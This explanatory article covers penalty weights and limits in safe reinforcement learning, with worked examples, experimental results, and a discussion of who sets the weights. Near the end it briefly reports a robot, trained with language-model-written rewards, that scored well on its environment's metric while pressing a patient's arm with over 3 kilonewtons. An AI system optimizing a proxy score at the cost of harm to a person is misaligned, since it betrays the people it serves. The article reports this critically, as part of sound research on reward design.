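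Szepesvári reaches the same conclusion with a smaller example. An agent starts in a left-hand state with probability 0.8 and otherwise in a right-hand state, and only its first step counts. On the left, it can stay and earn nothing, or move right, where it earns 1 task point but loses 1 safety point. On the right, it can only stay, and it earns 1 task point and 1 safety point. To meet the limit, it must average at least zero safety points.

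| Policy in the left-hand state | Task points | Safety points |
|---|---|---|
| always move | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| never move | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| move 25% of the time | 0.4 | 0 |

The best permitted policy moves 25% of the time and earns twice as much as never moving. With a weight of λ on the safety points, a move is worth 1 − λ, so the agent always moves when λ is below 1 and never moves when it is above 1. At λ = 1, moving and not moving are worth the same. If the agent instead starts on the left with probability 0.6, the best permitted policy moves 67% of the time, but the tie is still at λ = 1.

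Szepesvári compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each option a third of the time, Alice breaks even whatever she does, so she has no immediate reason to play each option equally often. She should still do so, because Bob could exploit any other strategy by changing his own. Similarly, the right policy for a constrained problem is the one whose penalized reward could not be lowered by changing the multiplier, and optimizing with a fixed weight does not check for this.

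### Can a single reward express a limit?

Szepesvári's post responds to Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, the hypothesis that all goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. If that were true in the narrowest sense, every constrained problem would have an equivalent reward, and a designer would only have to find it. Szepesvári concludes that the hypothesis appears limiting for problems with constraints, because combining the separate rewards with fixed weights isn't enough. In *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) prove a related result for a wider class of problems that includes constrained ones. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical model of an agent in an environment, and in a convex MDP the goal is a convex function of how often the agent visits each state and takes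 each action. They show that a reward that depends only on the current state and action, and stays the same over time, can't capture this wider class.

These results assume a fixed definition of the agent's state. If the monitoring robot's state also included a record of what has happened so far, the robot could do without randomness. It could repeat the cycle base, R₁, R₁, base, R₂, R₂, which spends two of its six steps in each place. An agent that sees only its current location can't follow this cycle, because it has to stay after its first step in R₁ and leave after its second.

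### Adding the weight to the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use the multiplier itself as that record. Their method has two phases. In training, the algorithm samples many values of λ and teaches a single policy to maximise the weighted reward for each of them, with λ as an extra input. This is ordinary reinforcement learning. The multiplier changes only once the trained agent is at work. For the delivery robot with a limit of 2%, the rule would be

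new λ = λ + η × (crash rate in the latest batch of trips − 2%), or zero if that is negative

where η sets the size of the adjustment. The trained policy would be the sweep over the routes: route 1 below 16.7, route 2 up to 57.1, then route 4 up to 600. Suppose η is 100 and each batch is large enough for its crash rate to be close to the true one. A batch on route 2 then raises λ by 2, and a batch on route 4 lowers it by 1.5. Once λ reaches 57.1, it hovers there, and the rises and falls balance when the robot makes three batches by route 2 for every four by route 4. The average crash rate is

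(3 × 4% + 4 × 0.5%) / 7 = 2%

and route 2's share is 3/7, the 43% from the mixed policy. The designer supplied only the limit and η.

Here the multiplier λ tracks the running total of how far the robot has exceeded its limit. When the excess grows, the robot switches to a safer route, and when the excess has been offset, it switches to a faster one. Because λ can't fall below zero, a long safe period can offset only a limited amount of later risk.

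Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that an agent run this way meets all its limits in the long run with probability one, and that its average reward falls short of the best possible by at most η × B²/2, where B is the most any single step can differ from its limit. Their main theorem assumes bounded rewards, a policy that meets every limit with some margin, and unbiased measurements of each policy's performance. The reward guarantee can be weak when η is large. If each trip counts as one step, B is 0.98 for the delivery robot, and with η = 100 the permitted shortfall is 48 points, more than the robot could ever earn. With η = 1 the shortfall is at most about half a point, but λ then needs more than 2,200 batches to rise from zero to 57.1.

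The slow start matters because the limit holds only as a long-run average. Even with η = 100, the robot makes three batches of trips by route 1 and 17 by route 2 before it takes route 4 for the first time. Later safe trips bring the average down but don't undo the early crashes.

In their simulation of the monitoring problem, the trained agent never used the correct 50–50 policy. It alternated between always leaving a region and always staying there, yet it still spent an average of a third of its time there. A larger test had four regions in which the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements. That test had no task reward, so it didn't measure how much return the method gives up.

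A designer could also save every policy that appears while the multiplier λ is changing and pick one at random for each episode. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that this average policy has the same guarantees. But a network with averaged parameters doesn't behave like a mix of the original networks, so the designer would have to store every policy, which Calvo-Fullana and colleagues consider impractical. Szepesvári suggests changing λ much faster than the policy during training so that the policy can settle on the right mix, although he had not seen a complete proof that this works. Many algorithms instead change the policy faster than λ, and both may oscillate.

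Other methods, such as Sootla and colleagues' safety budget, add the accumulated cost, rather than the multiplier, to the state. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) combines this with a deduction from the reward when the agent breaks the limit. Its stated advantage is that the agent knows its exact cost so far, so training can trace a violation more precisely to the actions that caused it. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) applies the idea to tasks that never end. It adjusts the reward at each step according to the change in the running total, whereas Sootla and colleagues impose an infinite cost. The adjustment stays within fixed bounds, which makes it possible to bound both the lost reward and the total violation.

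## What have experiments found when people set the weight by hand?

Even when some fixed weight produces the safety level a designer wants, the designer still has to find it, usually by training one agent after another. Several research groups have done this systematically and published the results for each weight.

### One weight for five obstacles

In the navigation test by Paternain and colleagues, the agent must cross a square field, ten units on each side, to reach a goal near one corner. The field contains five obstacles, each with a required safety of 99.9%. At every step the agent loses points equal to the square of its distance from the goal, so it scores best by getting there quickly.

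The researchers first let an algorithm choose the weights. The agent received a separate bonus for staying outside each of five obstacles, and the algorithm adjusted these bonuses over 40,000 rounds of training. Every 4,000 rounds, the researchers ran 500 tests of the current policy. Average safety reached the required level for every obstacle after about 10,000 rounds, and by the end the policy was safer than required.

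The lowest of the five final weights, 1.128, was for a circle in the middle of the field, which the agent can pass with a small detour. The highest, 2.835, was for a rectangle close to the goal, which is much harder to get around. To check that the weights reflect this difficulty, the researchers removed one obstacle at a time and retrained the agent. Its reward improved most without the rectangle and least without the circle.

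Then they tried a simpler approach, using one fixed weight for all five obstacles. With a weight of 1.128, the agent missed the safety requirement on average, and its results still varied widely late in training. With 2.835, it met the requirement but earned less than with five separate weights, presumably because the weight was higher than necessary for four of the obstacles.

The weight that was unsafe and the one that reduced reward differ by only a factor of 2.5. Both came from the algorithm, so a designer working by hand would have had trouble getting even that close. The size of the task reward is also a poor guide to the weight. At one of the starting points in the paper, the agent loses 112.5 points per step because of its distance from the goal, about 40 times the highest weight. A designer who chose weights of the same size as the task reward would have started far too high.

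The researchers tried only two shared weights, and a value between them might have met the requirement at a smaller loss. A target of 99.9% is also hard to check with 500 tests. A policy that hits an obstacle on 0.2% of its runs, twice the permitted rate, has about a 37% chance of completing 500 runs without a hit.

### How many runs it takes to hit a target

Ramirez and colleagues ran two experiments that show how much searching it can take to set a single coefficient. Both are classification tasks, in which a model learns to sort examples into classes. They don't involve reinforcement learning, so there is no agent or environment.

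One is the seven-run search for a network that keeps at most half of its parameters. The network had to recognise handwritten digits, and the researchers halved the interval between coefficients on a logarithmic scale:

| Run | Coefficient | Parameters kept | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% | 99.97% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% | 99.97% |
| 3 | 0.032 | 68.1% | 99.96% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% | 100.00% |
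| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% | 100.00% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% | 99.99% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% | 99.99% |

The table hardly supports Ramirez and colleagues' claim that a coefficient of 1 removes too many parameters and reduces performance. Run 2 already met the limit, and its accuracy was only 0.02 points below that of run 7. The other five runs were needed only to get close to 50%.

Landing close to the target mattered much more in the other experiment, with the classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. The data were 400 points in a plane, half of them in each class, so the requirement forced the classifier to make mistakes. These are some of the results for the 20 coefficients, none of which hit the target:

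| Coefficient | Average probability of the class | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 99.75% |
| 0.1 | 50.2% | 99.75% |
| 1 | 54.2% | 99.5% |
| 2.15 | 75.0% | 74.0% |
| 4.6 | 88.9% | 50.25% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 50.0% |

Below 1, the coefficient has almost no effect, and at 4.6 and above, the classifier does little better than guessing. Only a coefficient of 2.15 met the requirement without ruining the classifier, and it overshot by five percentage points. That overshoot greatly reduced accuracy, since a classifier that landed on 70% was about 84% accurate.

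The 84% came from an adaptive method, which changes the coefficient during training. The designer chooses only a step size, which sets how fast the coefficient changes. Ramirez and colleagues tried the same 20 numbers as step sizes, and 15 of them reached the target. The five smallest changed the coefficient too slowly to reach it before training ended.

The caveat that a finer grid might succeed is probably right, since the adaptive method settled on a coefficient of about 1.83, between the values of 1 and 2.15 tried by hand. Halving that gap twice on a logarithmic scale gives 1.47 and then 1.78, so a person searching by hand would probably have needed only a few more runs of about five seconds each. The experiment shows that a coefficient off by a factor of two fails, even though a step size off by a factor of 1,000 still works.

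### A fine sweep on control tasks

Training an agent takes far longer than five seconds, and its results depend more on luck. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured both effects on eight simulated tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of tests for safe learning. In four tasks a robot has to navigate safely, and in the other four it has to move without going too fast. The researchers trained ten agents at each of 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10, with each weight about 21% larger than the one before. The ten agents differed only in the random numbers used during training, and each trained for 35 million steps.

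The whole study took 2,480 training runs and about 57,000 core-hours (hours of work by one processor core), or roughly 23 core-hours per run. At that rate, a sweep of 25 weights with ten agents each takes about 5,700 core-hours for a single task.

Plotting return against cost, the amount of unsafe behaviour, gave Spoor and colleagues a measured version of the trade-off curve for every task. The curves had very different shapes, and the best weight depended strongly on the task. For each of two cost limits, the researchers then picked the fixed weight that suited it best. These are the averages for the navigation tasks:

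| Task | Limit 10: return, cost | Limit 25: return, cost |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 43.42, 3.91 | 45.16, 4.75 |
| Goal | 5.80, 8.49 | 23.80, 25.48 |
| Button | 0.28, 11.39 | 3.79, 14.11 |
| Push | 0.88, 11.88 | 4.96, 28.05 |

In four of the eight cases, the average cost exceeded the limit, even though the researchers had chosen the weight from a fine grid with that limit in mind. In the Button task with a limit of 25, the agents used little more than half of what the limit allowed. An automatic method that used nearly all of it earned 5.41, while the fixed-weight agents earned 3.79. But when Spoor and colleagues compared two automatic methods with the fixed weights, they found that the best choice depended on the task and the limit.

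The table also shows that the limit affects return much more in some tasks than in others. In the Goal task, raising the limit from 10 to 25 quadruples the return, so a weight that makes the agent slightly too cautious loses a lot of reward. In the Circle task, the same change adds less than two points. A designer can't know which kind of task they have before seeing part of the trade-off curve.

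Agents trained with the same weight can differ widely in cost. In the Goal task with a limit of 10, the ten agents had an average cost of 8.49, with a standard deviation of 4.84. If the costs follow a normal distribution, more than a third of agents trained with that weight exceed the limit, even though the average is below it. A designer who trains one agent per weight may therefore reject a good weight or accept a bad one by chance.

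### When no weight in the sweep works well

In some sweeps, every weight gave a disappointing result. Weights & Biases trained agents in SafeLife, a game on a grid where patterns of cells grow, move and die out by fixed rules. The agent has a task and loses points for side effects, meaning damage to patterns unrelated to the task.

When the job was to create new patterns, agents could earn a moderately high reward or cause few side effects, but not both. Weights & Biases rated each agent with a combined score:

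score = 75 × reward + 25 × (1 − length/1000) − 200 × side effects

An agent that does nothing for 1,000 steps scores zero. Every agent in the sweep scored below zero, so doing nothing would have been better at every penalty weight. But this result depends on the weights of 75 and 200 in the score, which somebody also chose by hand. If the score penalized side effects less, some of these agents would beat doing nothing.

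Removing patterns was easier, and many agents earned high scores. Changing the penalty weight made little difference until it reached about 0.35. Above that, the reward dropped quickly, and at slightly higher weights side effects fell to almost nothing. At weights between the two drops, agents earned less reward without being any safer. Optimal policies give up reward only when doing so reduces side effects, so these agents must have fallen short of the best policy for their weight. A better training method might have found a useful compromise there.

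In a third task, the agent had to reach an exit past fragile green patterns, which suffered lasting damage if it walked through them, and yellow patterns, which soon recovered from any disturbance. Weights & Biases varied both the penalty weight and the discount factor, expecting that an agent that valued later rewards more would be better at finding distant exits. The discount factor mattered little. Higher penalties reduced side effects, but substantial damage remained, and no agent reliably learned to walk through the yellow patterns and avoid the green ones. A heavier penalty only makes damage count for more, and the agent still has to learn from experience which patterns are fragile.

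Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, applied the weight after training. Their agent is a neural network that adapts to an unfamiliar task by using the record of its earlier attempts, while its parameters stay fixed. The network also predicts the immediate cost of each action. The researchers multiply the probability of each action by

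e^(−λ × predicted cost)

and rescale the results so that they add up to one. A larger λ makes costly actions rarer. Because λ plays no part in training, trying another value doesn't require a new agent, which makes a wide sweep affordable.

They tried eight fixed values from 0.3 to 1,000 on five simulated tasks. In each task the agent had a cost budget per episode, and the researchers wanted the value with the fewest episodes over budget that didn't clearly reduce the return. They chose it on training tasks and then tested it on new ones:

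| Task | Chosen λ | Over budget with λ = 0 | Over budget with chosen λ | Return with λ = 0 | Return with chosen λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | 0.3 | 20.9% | 19.0% | 0.877 | 0.831 |
| PointGoal | 1 | 13.9% | 13.7% | 0.156 | 0.150 |
| CarGoal | 0.3 | 20.1% | 18.7% | 0.506 | 0.484 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.3 | 18.2% | 18.0% | 220.9 | 220.8 |
| Ant | 10 | 21.0% | 17.4% | 289.0 | 274.4 |

In CarGoal, a simulated car looking for a hidden goal, no weight met the rule. Kwon and colleagues used 0.3 because its return came closest. It was also the smallest weight they tried, so the range they tested may have started too high. In the other tasks the rule selected a weight, but the improvement was small. In Ant, where it was largest, the agent still went over budget in more than one episode in six.

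In PointGoal and CarGoal, the share of episodes over budget sometimes rose as λ rose. Kwon and colleagues prove that, for a given history, a larger λ never increases the predicted cost of the agent's next action. But a different action leads to a different history, and the network predicts only the immediate cost, so an agent that avoids a small cost now may incur larger costs later.

### Several requirements at once

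So far each search has been for a single number. With several safety terms, the designer has to find a combination. A grid with n values for each of k weights has

n × n × … × n = nᵏ

combinations. With seven values per weight, a designer who wanted to set the weights for Paternain and colleagues' five obstacles separately would have to train 7⁵ = 16,807 agents. Using one shared weight reduces this to seven, at the price of the reward lost on the easier obstacles.

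Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, tested how such a search fares in practice. Their interest was in characters for video games, and several of them did the work at the games company Ubisoft. The agent had to reach a goal in an arena while meeting up to three requirements:

- look at a marker at least 90% of the time
- stay off forbidden ground, shown as lava, at least 99% of the time
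- have energy left at least 99% of the time

Each requirement had its own penalty, and the researchers tried seven sizes for each, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. They trained every agent for three million steps and tested it on 1,000 episodes.

| Requirements | Training runs | Agents that met them all and did the main task well |
|---|---|---|
| marker | 7 | many |
| marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
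| marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

When the marker was the only requirement, all seven weights produced agents that met it, and many of these agents were also good at reaching the goal. With all three requirements, the researchers trained for more than a billion steps without producing a usable agent.

The two successful combinations in the middle row were 0.10 with 2.0 and 0.25 with 1.0, while 0.10 with 1.0 and 0.25 with 2.0 both failed. If this pattern isn't due to chance, a designer can't tune the weights one at a time. But Roy and colleagues trained only one agent for each combination, and Spoor and colleagues' results show that agents trained with the same weight can differ considerably. Repeating the 49 runs could easily produce a different successful pair.

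The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of adding requirements from the effect of their difficulty. Roy and colleagues point out that looking at a marker barely interferes with walking to a goal, whereas the lava is often in the way. They didn't report a search with the lava penalty alone. If that search had also produced few usable agents, much of the drop from the first row to the second would be due to the lava itself. Either way, each added weight multiplies the number of runs in the grid by seven.

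Roy and colleagues accept that expert knowledge or a better search strategy can reduce the work of trying every combination of weights, but they expect setting weights by hand to fail as tasks become more complex. A better search would require training fewer agents, but only two of the 49 combinations in their grid succeeded, which leaves little to guide the search.

### Where a short search was enough

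None of the researchers in these experiments could tell from the weight alone how safe the result would be, and a value that worked in one task did little to help them choose a value for the next. Kwon and colleagues ended up with values of λ from 0.3 to 10 for the same kind of agent.

Some of the searches were still easy. Roy and colleagues' agent kept looking at the marker with any of seven weights. In Spoor and colleagues' Circle task, agents trained with the fixed weight for a limit of 25 used less than a fifth of the permitted cost, yet earned 45.16, close to the 46.10 earned by the best automatic method. The digit classifier met its limit on the second run with almost no loss of accuracy. In Kwon and colleagues' Ant task, 17.4% of episodes went over budget with λ fixed at 10, compared with 18.4% when λ was adjusted between episodes, although the agent with the fixed λ also earned slightly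 less.

In the marker, Circle and digit examples, meeting the requirement barely reduced performance on the main task. The trade-off curve is then nearly flat around the limit, so a weight that makes the agent more careful than necessary does little harm. Ramirez and colleagues concede that moderate tuning of a fixed coefficient is often enough for an acceptable balance. They object to relying on such tuning when the requirement is not negotiable, because an acceptable balance may still break the limit.

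A designer can check for this easy case with one extra training run at a weight of zero. No agent that respects the limit can earn more than the best agent that ignores it. So if the agent trained with the penalty meets the limit and earns nearly as much as the one trained without it, no other weight can improve the return by much. This assumes that the run without a penalty came close to the best possible return. In a noisy task, the designer would need several runs at each weight.

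The check can end a search early, but it can't show that a longer search would succeed. In the 70% classification task, accuracy was 99.75% without a penalty and 74% with a coefficient of 2.15, a drop of almost 26 percentage points. The adaptive method recovered only about 10 of those points, and meeting the requirement probably accounts for most of the remaining loss.

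## Why does the choice fall to domain experts, and how well do they make it?

In these experiments, a bad weight wasted only computer time. A company that sends robots onto real streets has more to lose, so it needs someone who can get the weight right. Paternain and colleagues write that balancing risk against the task by hand is often slow and difficult, and that it takes expert knowledge of the application and its domain.

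They cite three papers for this. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor's *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) presents an algorithm that adjusts the penalty weight during training. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) is a collection of small test environments, and *Simple Random Search Provides a Competitive Approach to Reinforcement Learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) proposes a simple training method. These papers can illustrate how easily a reward goes wrong, but none of them studies domain experts or measures how well they choose.

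Paternain and colleagues' own navigation test is better evidence, because the right weight for each obstacle depended on how hard that obstacle was to get around. Anyone setting the weights by hand would have had to know the terrain.

### What the designer has to know

Knowing the terrain is only part of it. For the delivery robot, the designer needs answers to four questions:

| Question | Example | Who can usually answer it |
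|---|---|---|
| How bad is each outcome? | what a crash costs compared with a late parcel | the delivery company, its insurer, people on the street |
| How much risk is acceptable? | crashes on at most 1% of trips | the company, a regulator |
| How does the environment behave? | which routes exist, what they earn and how often they lead to a crash | nobody, until the robot has driven them |
| How does training respond to the size of the rewards? | whether a penalty of 600 slows learning | an engineer, usually after trying it |

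A logistics manager can usually say how bad a crash is and how many are tolerable, which is enough to set a limit of 1%. To turn that limit into a weight, the manager would also have to know that any weight between 57.1 and 600 puts the robot on route 4, a range that depends on the rewards and crash rates of the other routes. An engineer would then have to check whether the training algorithm works with a penalty of that size.

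The manager's answers can also contradict each other without anybody noticing. Suppose the manager says a crash is as bad as losing 100 points, and that at most one trip in a thousand may end in a crash. With a weight of 100, the robot takes route 4 and crashes on five trips in a thousand. Only route 5 meets the limit, and the robot won't take it unless the weight is above 600. If the city had a crash-free route worth 6.8 points, the robot would take it at a weight of 100, and the two answers would agree. So the manager can't check the answers against each other without knowing what routes the city has.

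It is also harder than it seems to say how bad an outcome is. Knox and colleagues soon ran into trouble when they tried to write a few terms of a reward function for a self-driving car. An obvious measure of progress, the share of the route completed, gives the same score to a taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway as to one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second. Breaking traffic law is also hard to score, because the consequences include fines, lost time and possibly prison, which have no obvious common unit.

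The answers also vary between places and people. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that good driving depends on the region, the weather and the kind of road, and finds that researchers pay too little attention to designing the reward. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a metric that practitioners can use to check a reward function against a stakeholder's preferences. It warns that the metric may mislead them if the stakeholder's stated preferences don't match the stakeholder's real beliefs.

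### The crash rates in published driving rewards

Driving is a good test of whether designers' rewards reflect how serious harm is, because most people have a rough idea of what crash rate is acceptable. Of the nine driving rewards that Knox and colleagues could analyse, only two had a break-even point, a crash rate at which driving and staying parked score the same.

One of the two comes from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues, whose car learns to cross an intersection. The car loses 0.01 points at every step of 0.2 seconds, loses 10 points for a collision and earns 1 point for getting across. Knox and colleagues assume that a crossing takes 4 seconds and covers about 20 metres, and they use the task's time limit of 20 seconds. The three outcomes are then worth:

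- crossing safely: 20 × (−0.01) + 1 = 0.8
- crashing halfway: 10 × (−0.01) − 10 = −10.1
- never entering the intersection: 100 × (−0.01) = −1

The break-even probability of success, q, solves

−1 = q × 0.8 + (1 − q) × (−10.1)

which gives q = 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835. At that point the car completes about five crossings per crash. Counting the half crossing that ends in the crash, it drives about 110 metres per collision. A car that hits something every 120 metres therefore scores higher than one that waits. To move the break-even point to 100,000 km, the collision penalty would have to be about nine million points.

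The other reward function, from a system called LeTS-Drive for driving through crowds, looks far stricter. Its collision penalty is 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), where v is the car's speed in metres per second. At the average speed in the tests, that comes to about 2,300 points. But a trip is only about 40 metres long, and a car that stands still until the time limit loses 120 points, compared with about 31 for a car that completes the trip. Each completed trip therefore gains 89 points over standing still, and 25 completed trips make up for one crash. The break-even point is about 1 km per collision. (Knox and colleagues print −515.71 as the return for the crash, but their formula gives about −2,342, and that value fits the rest of their calculation.)

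The other seven have no break-even point, in most cases because the car earns points many times a second, while the collision penalty is a single deduction. The table compares the two for five of these reward functions, at the speeds Knox and colleagues assume:

| Task | Collision penalty | Reward per second of good driving | Driving time that earns the penalty back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban driving (2020) | 1 | 10 | 0.1 s |
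| Urban driving from camera images (2018) | 100 | 600 | 0.17 s |
| Roundabout (2019) | 10 | 49 | 0.2 s |
| Highway (2019) | 10 | 30 | 0.33 s |
| Urban driving with a motion planner (2020) | 50 | 7.5 | 6.7 s |

The highway figure also assumes 30 steps per second because the paper's first author didn't know the true rate. A different rate would change the 0.33 seconds but not the overall pattern.

These figures don't mean that the researchers thought such crash rates acceptable. They were training cars in simulators and mostly judged them by measures other than the return. Of eight papers that Knox and colleagues checked, only three reported the return at all. Eight research groups also told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. All eight had written a weighted sum, then changed its weights or terms by hand until the car drove to their satisfaction. Weights chosen this way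 reflect what helped one algorithm learn, and needn't reflect how bad the designers think a collision is.

Knox and colleagues object to this process because the reward function defines the task, so a designer who adjusts it to suit an algorithm is changing the task. The adjusted reward may not work with another algorithm or after longer training. They accept trial and error for tuning extra rewards meant only to guide learning, provided the designer keeps these separate from the true reward. They also accept correcting the reward after watching an agent and realising that the original measure of success was wrong.

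### Thirty experts and a grid world

The driving papers record what experts produced, but not how they worked. Booth, Knox and colleagues watched experts at work in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). They first surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners, and 92% said they had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. They then asked 30 experts to train the best agent they could on a small task. According to *LiveTune* (2023), which reused the study's data, the participants came from leading US universities and had an hour each.

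The agent in the task moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and then it must drink at the water before it can eat again. The measure of success is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent isn't hungry. The reward depends only on whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty, so a reward function consists of four numbers. The experts also chose the learning algorithm and its settings.

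Even with only four numbers to choose, 53% of the experts wrote a reward function whose optimal policy differed significantly from what they wanted, so a perfectly trained agent would have done the wrong thing. Also, 68% overfitted their reward function to their choice of algorithm or settings. It worked well there, but another reward function would have done better over a wider range.

Booth and colleagues trace some of the errors to how the experts thought about reward. They tended to grade each situation by how good it was, whereas the agent maximises the sum of all the grades. A designer might reasonably give 1 point for being fed, 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, and −1 for being both hungry and thirsty. The order is right. But suppose an agent that travels between food and water spends 30% of its steps fed, 40% hungry but not thirsty, and 30% hungry and thirsty. It then averages

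0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.2 points per step

An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking averages close to 0.5, so the best policy is never to eat. If the designer had given 1 point only for being fed, travelling would average 0.3 and drinking 0. The percentages are invented, but the mechanism doesn't depend on them.

The roundabout reward has the same flaw, which appears only when the rewards add up over a trip of 250 steps. Side by side, a deduction of 10 for a collision and a reward of about 5 for a good step look sensible, since a collision is the worst thing that can happen.

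Booth and colleagues also tested how much a good reward function depends on the training algorithm. They generated 5,196 reward functions for the grid world, leaving out those that obviously rewarded the wrong behaviour, and trained agents with different discount factors, learning rates and algorithms. Some reward functions did well in one setup and badly in another. The researchers ranked the reward functions by how well the trained agents did the task, and the rankings from different setups were largely uncorrelated. The best reward values for one algorithm are therefore a poor guide to the best values for another, even in the same grid world.

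The task had no safety penalty, and an hour is less time than a professional would spend. But the participants knew how the algorithms worked, the whole environment fitted on a screen, and they had an exact measure of success. A domain expert in the field, such as a logistics manager choosing a collision weight, has none of these advantages.

Better tools may help people without that training. *LiveTune* presents a tool that lets a person change the reward function and the settings while the agent is still learning. It repeats the experiment with seven people, only three of whom met the original study's criteria for expertise, and concludes that the tool improves results even for people without specialised training. Seven participants are too few to show how large the benefit is.

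### Language models as reward designers

Researchers have since used language models for much of this trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes the usual procedure. A language model reads a description of the task and writes several reward functions as code. The system trains an agent with each one, measures the results and passes them back to the model, which revises the code for the next round. According to the paper, reward functions made this way typically perform far better than those that people write.

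The language model can't predict the result from the numbers either. In one run, it wrote eight reward functions for a robot arm that had to press a button, and the resulting agents' success rates ranged from 0% to 89%. The first round of feedback also helps more than later ones. Most of the reward functions are weighted sums, and the paper suggests that later rounds help less because they mainly adjust the coefficients.

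The study compared six published methods and tested 30 variations in how they work. Only four clearly helped, and they were simple, such as summarising the feedback for the model. The researchers then built two new methods by combining simple choices, and these ranked first and second overall. In their experience, testing many options worked better than relying on intuition.

However, a search improves only what its score measures. In one of the study's tasks, a robot was trained to scratch an itch on a patient's arm. It did well on the test environment's own score but poorly on a separate score designed to reflect human preferences. At one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg and enough to cause severe pain.

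Two members of the research team also watched videos of the trained robots and rated how well they had completed their tasks. Their ratings agreed fairly well with the automatic scores on simple manipulation tasks, with a correlation of 0.78. The correlation was only 0.36 on the care tasks and 0.26 on tasks for human-shaped robots. The panel was small and not independent, although judging a force of 3 kilonewtons doesn't require a large panel.

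Automated search can make up for not knowing the environment or the algorithm, though it takes many training runs. But it can't determine how hard a robot may press on a patient's arm unless someone includes that limit in the score. A nurse could state the limit at once, in newtons, without knowing anything about reward coefficients.

### Who notices when the weight goes down?

Whoever chooses the weight can also change it later. Ramirez and colleagues argue that this makes it hard to hold anyone to a safety requirement. Raising a stated limit visibly relaxes the requirement, while lowering a penalty weight relaxes it just as much but can look like routine tuning.

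Suppose an engineer in the five-route city lowers the weight from 60 to 50 because deliveries are slow. The robot moves from route 4 to route 2, and its crash rate rises from 0.5% to 4%. The company's records show only that one setting among many fell by a sixth. If the company had instead limited the crash rate to 1%, somebody would have had to raise that limit to at least 4% to get the same result, and a manager or regulator reading the records would see what had changed.

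Ramirez and colleagues give the example of a classifier meant to treat two groups equally. A designer who uses a penalty can allow a small gap between the groups to improve accuracy, then report the accuracy without the size of the gap. A stated limit on the gap, by contrast, is a claim about the trained model that other people can check and dispute.

The driving papers suggest that this is a practical problem. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined most closely, only one fully described its reward function, discount factor, step length and the conditions that end an episode. For the other nine, they had to ask the authors. Without those details, a reader can't work out the break-even crash rate or notice that it has changed.

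The argument is sound, but it supports publishing a limit more than it supports any particular way of training. A company could train its robot with a fixed weight, promise a crash rate of at most 1% and let an outside inspector count the crashes. It would be as accountable as a company that trained with the limit built in. If nobody outside the engineering team sees the limit, the team can raise it unnoticed, just as it could lower a weight. Ramirez and colleagues also acknowledge that a model can meet its limit on the training data and still break it in use, so somebody has to measure the result either way. With a fixed weight, though, a team can easily train the model without ever writing down a limit.

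### When a weight is an honest price

Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty may suit the problem better than a limit when the designer wants to discourage something and there is no clear threshold. Under a 1% limit, a crash rate of 0.99% is acceptable and 1.01% is not, though few people would see much difference between the two.

The case for a weight is strongest when the harm has an agreed price. Suppose each point in the five-route example is worth one dollar, and a crash only damages property. The designer can then set the weight equal to the average repair bill, so the robot takes extra risk only when the extra earnings exceed the extra damage. The table compares this weight with a 1% limit on crashes. The net value is the expected reward minus the expected damage.

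| Average damage per crash | With the weight set to the damage | With a 1% limit and no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | route 2, net value $7.80 | route 4, net value $6.85 |
| $1,000 | route 5, net value $4.00 | route 4, net value $2.00 |

At $30 the limit is too strict, because the robot gives up $2.00 of reward per trip to avoid $1.05 of damage. The limit is too lenient at $1,000, because the robot isn't rewarded for being safer than the limit requires, even though the safer route would be worth $2.00 more per trip. A designer can also subtract the price from the reward and keep the limit, which corrects the choice at $1,000 but not at $30.

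Knox and colleagues suggest a similar approach for self-driving cars, in which the designer expresses every outcome in money and can then add the terms without separate weights. They were surprised to find that some outcomes already have an official price. Several US government agencies use a "value of statistical life", which puts a monetary value on reducing a small risk of death. The Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million, so lowering one person's risk of death by one in a million was worth $11.60. By comparison, if crossing the intersection in Isele and colleagues' task were worth a dollar, a collision would cost ten dollars under their reward function.

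A price in dollars is also easier to dispute than a bare coefficient. Anyone can ask why a collision is priced at $10 when repairing a bumper costs more, and an insurer or a safety regulator can answer without understanding the training algorithm. This partly answers Ramirez and colleagues' objection, since lowering an official price is as visible as raising a limit.

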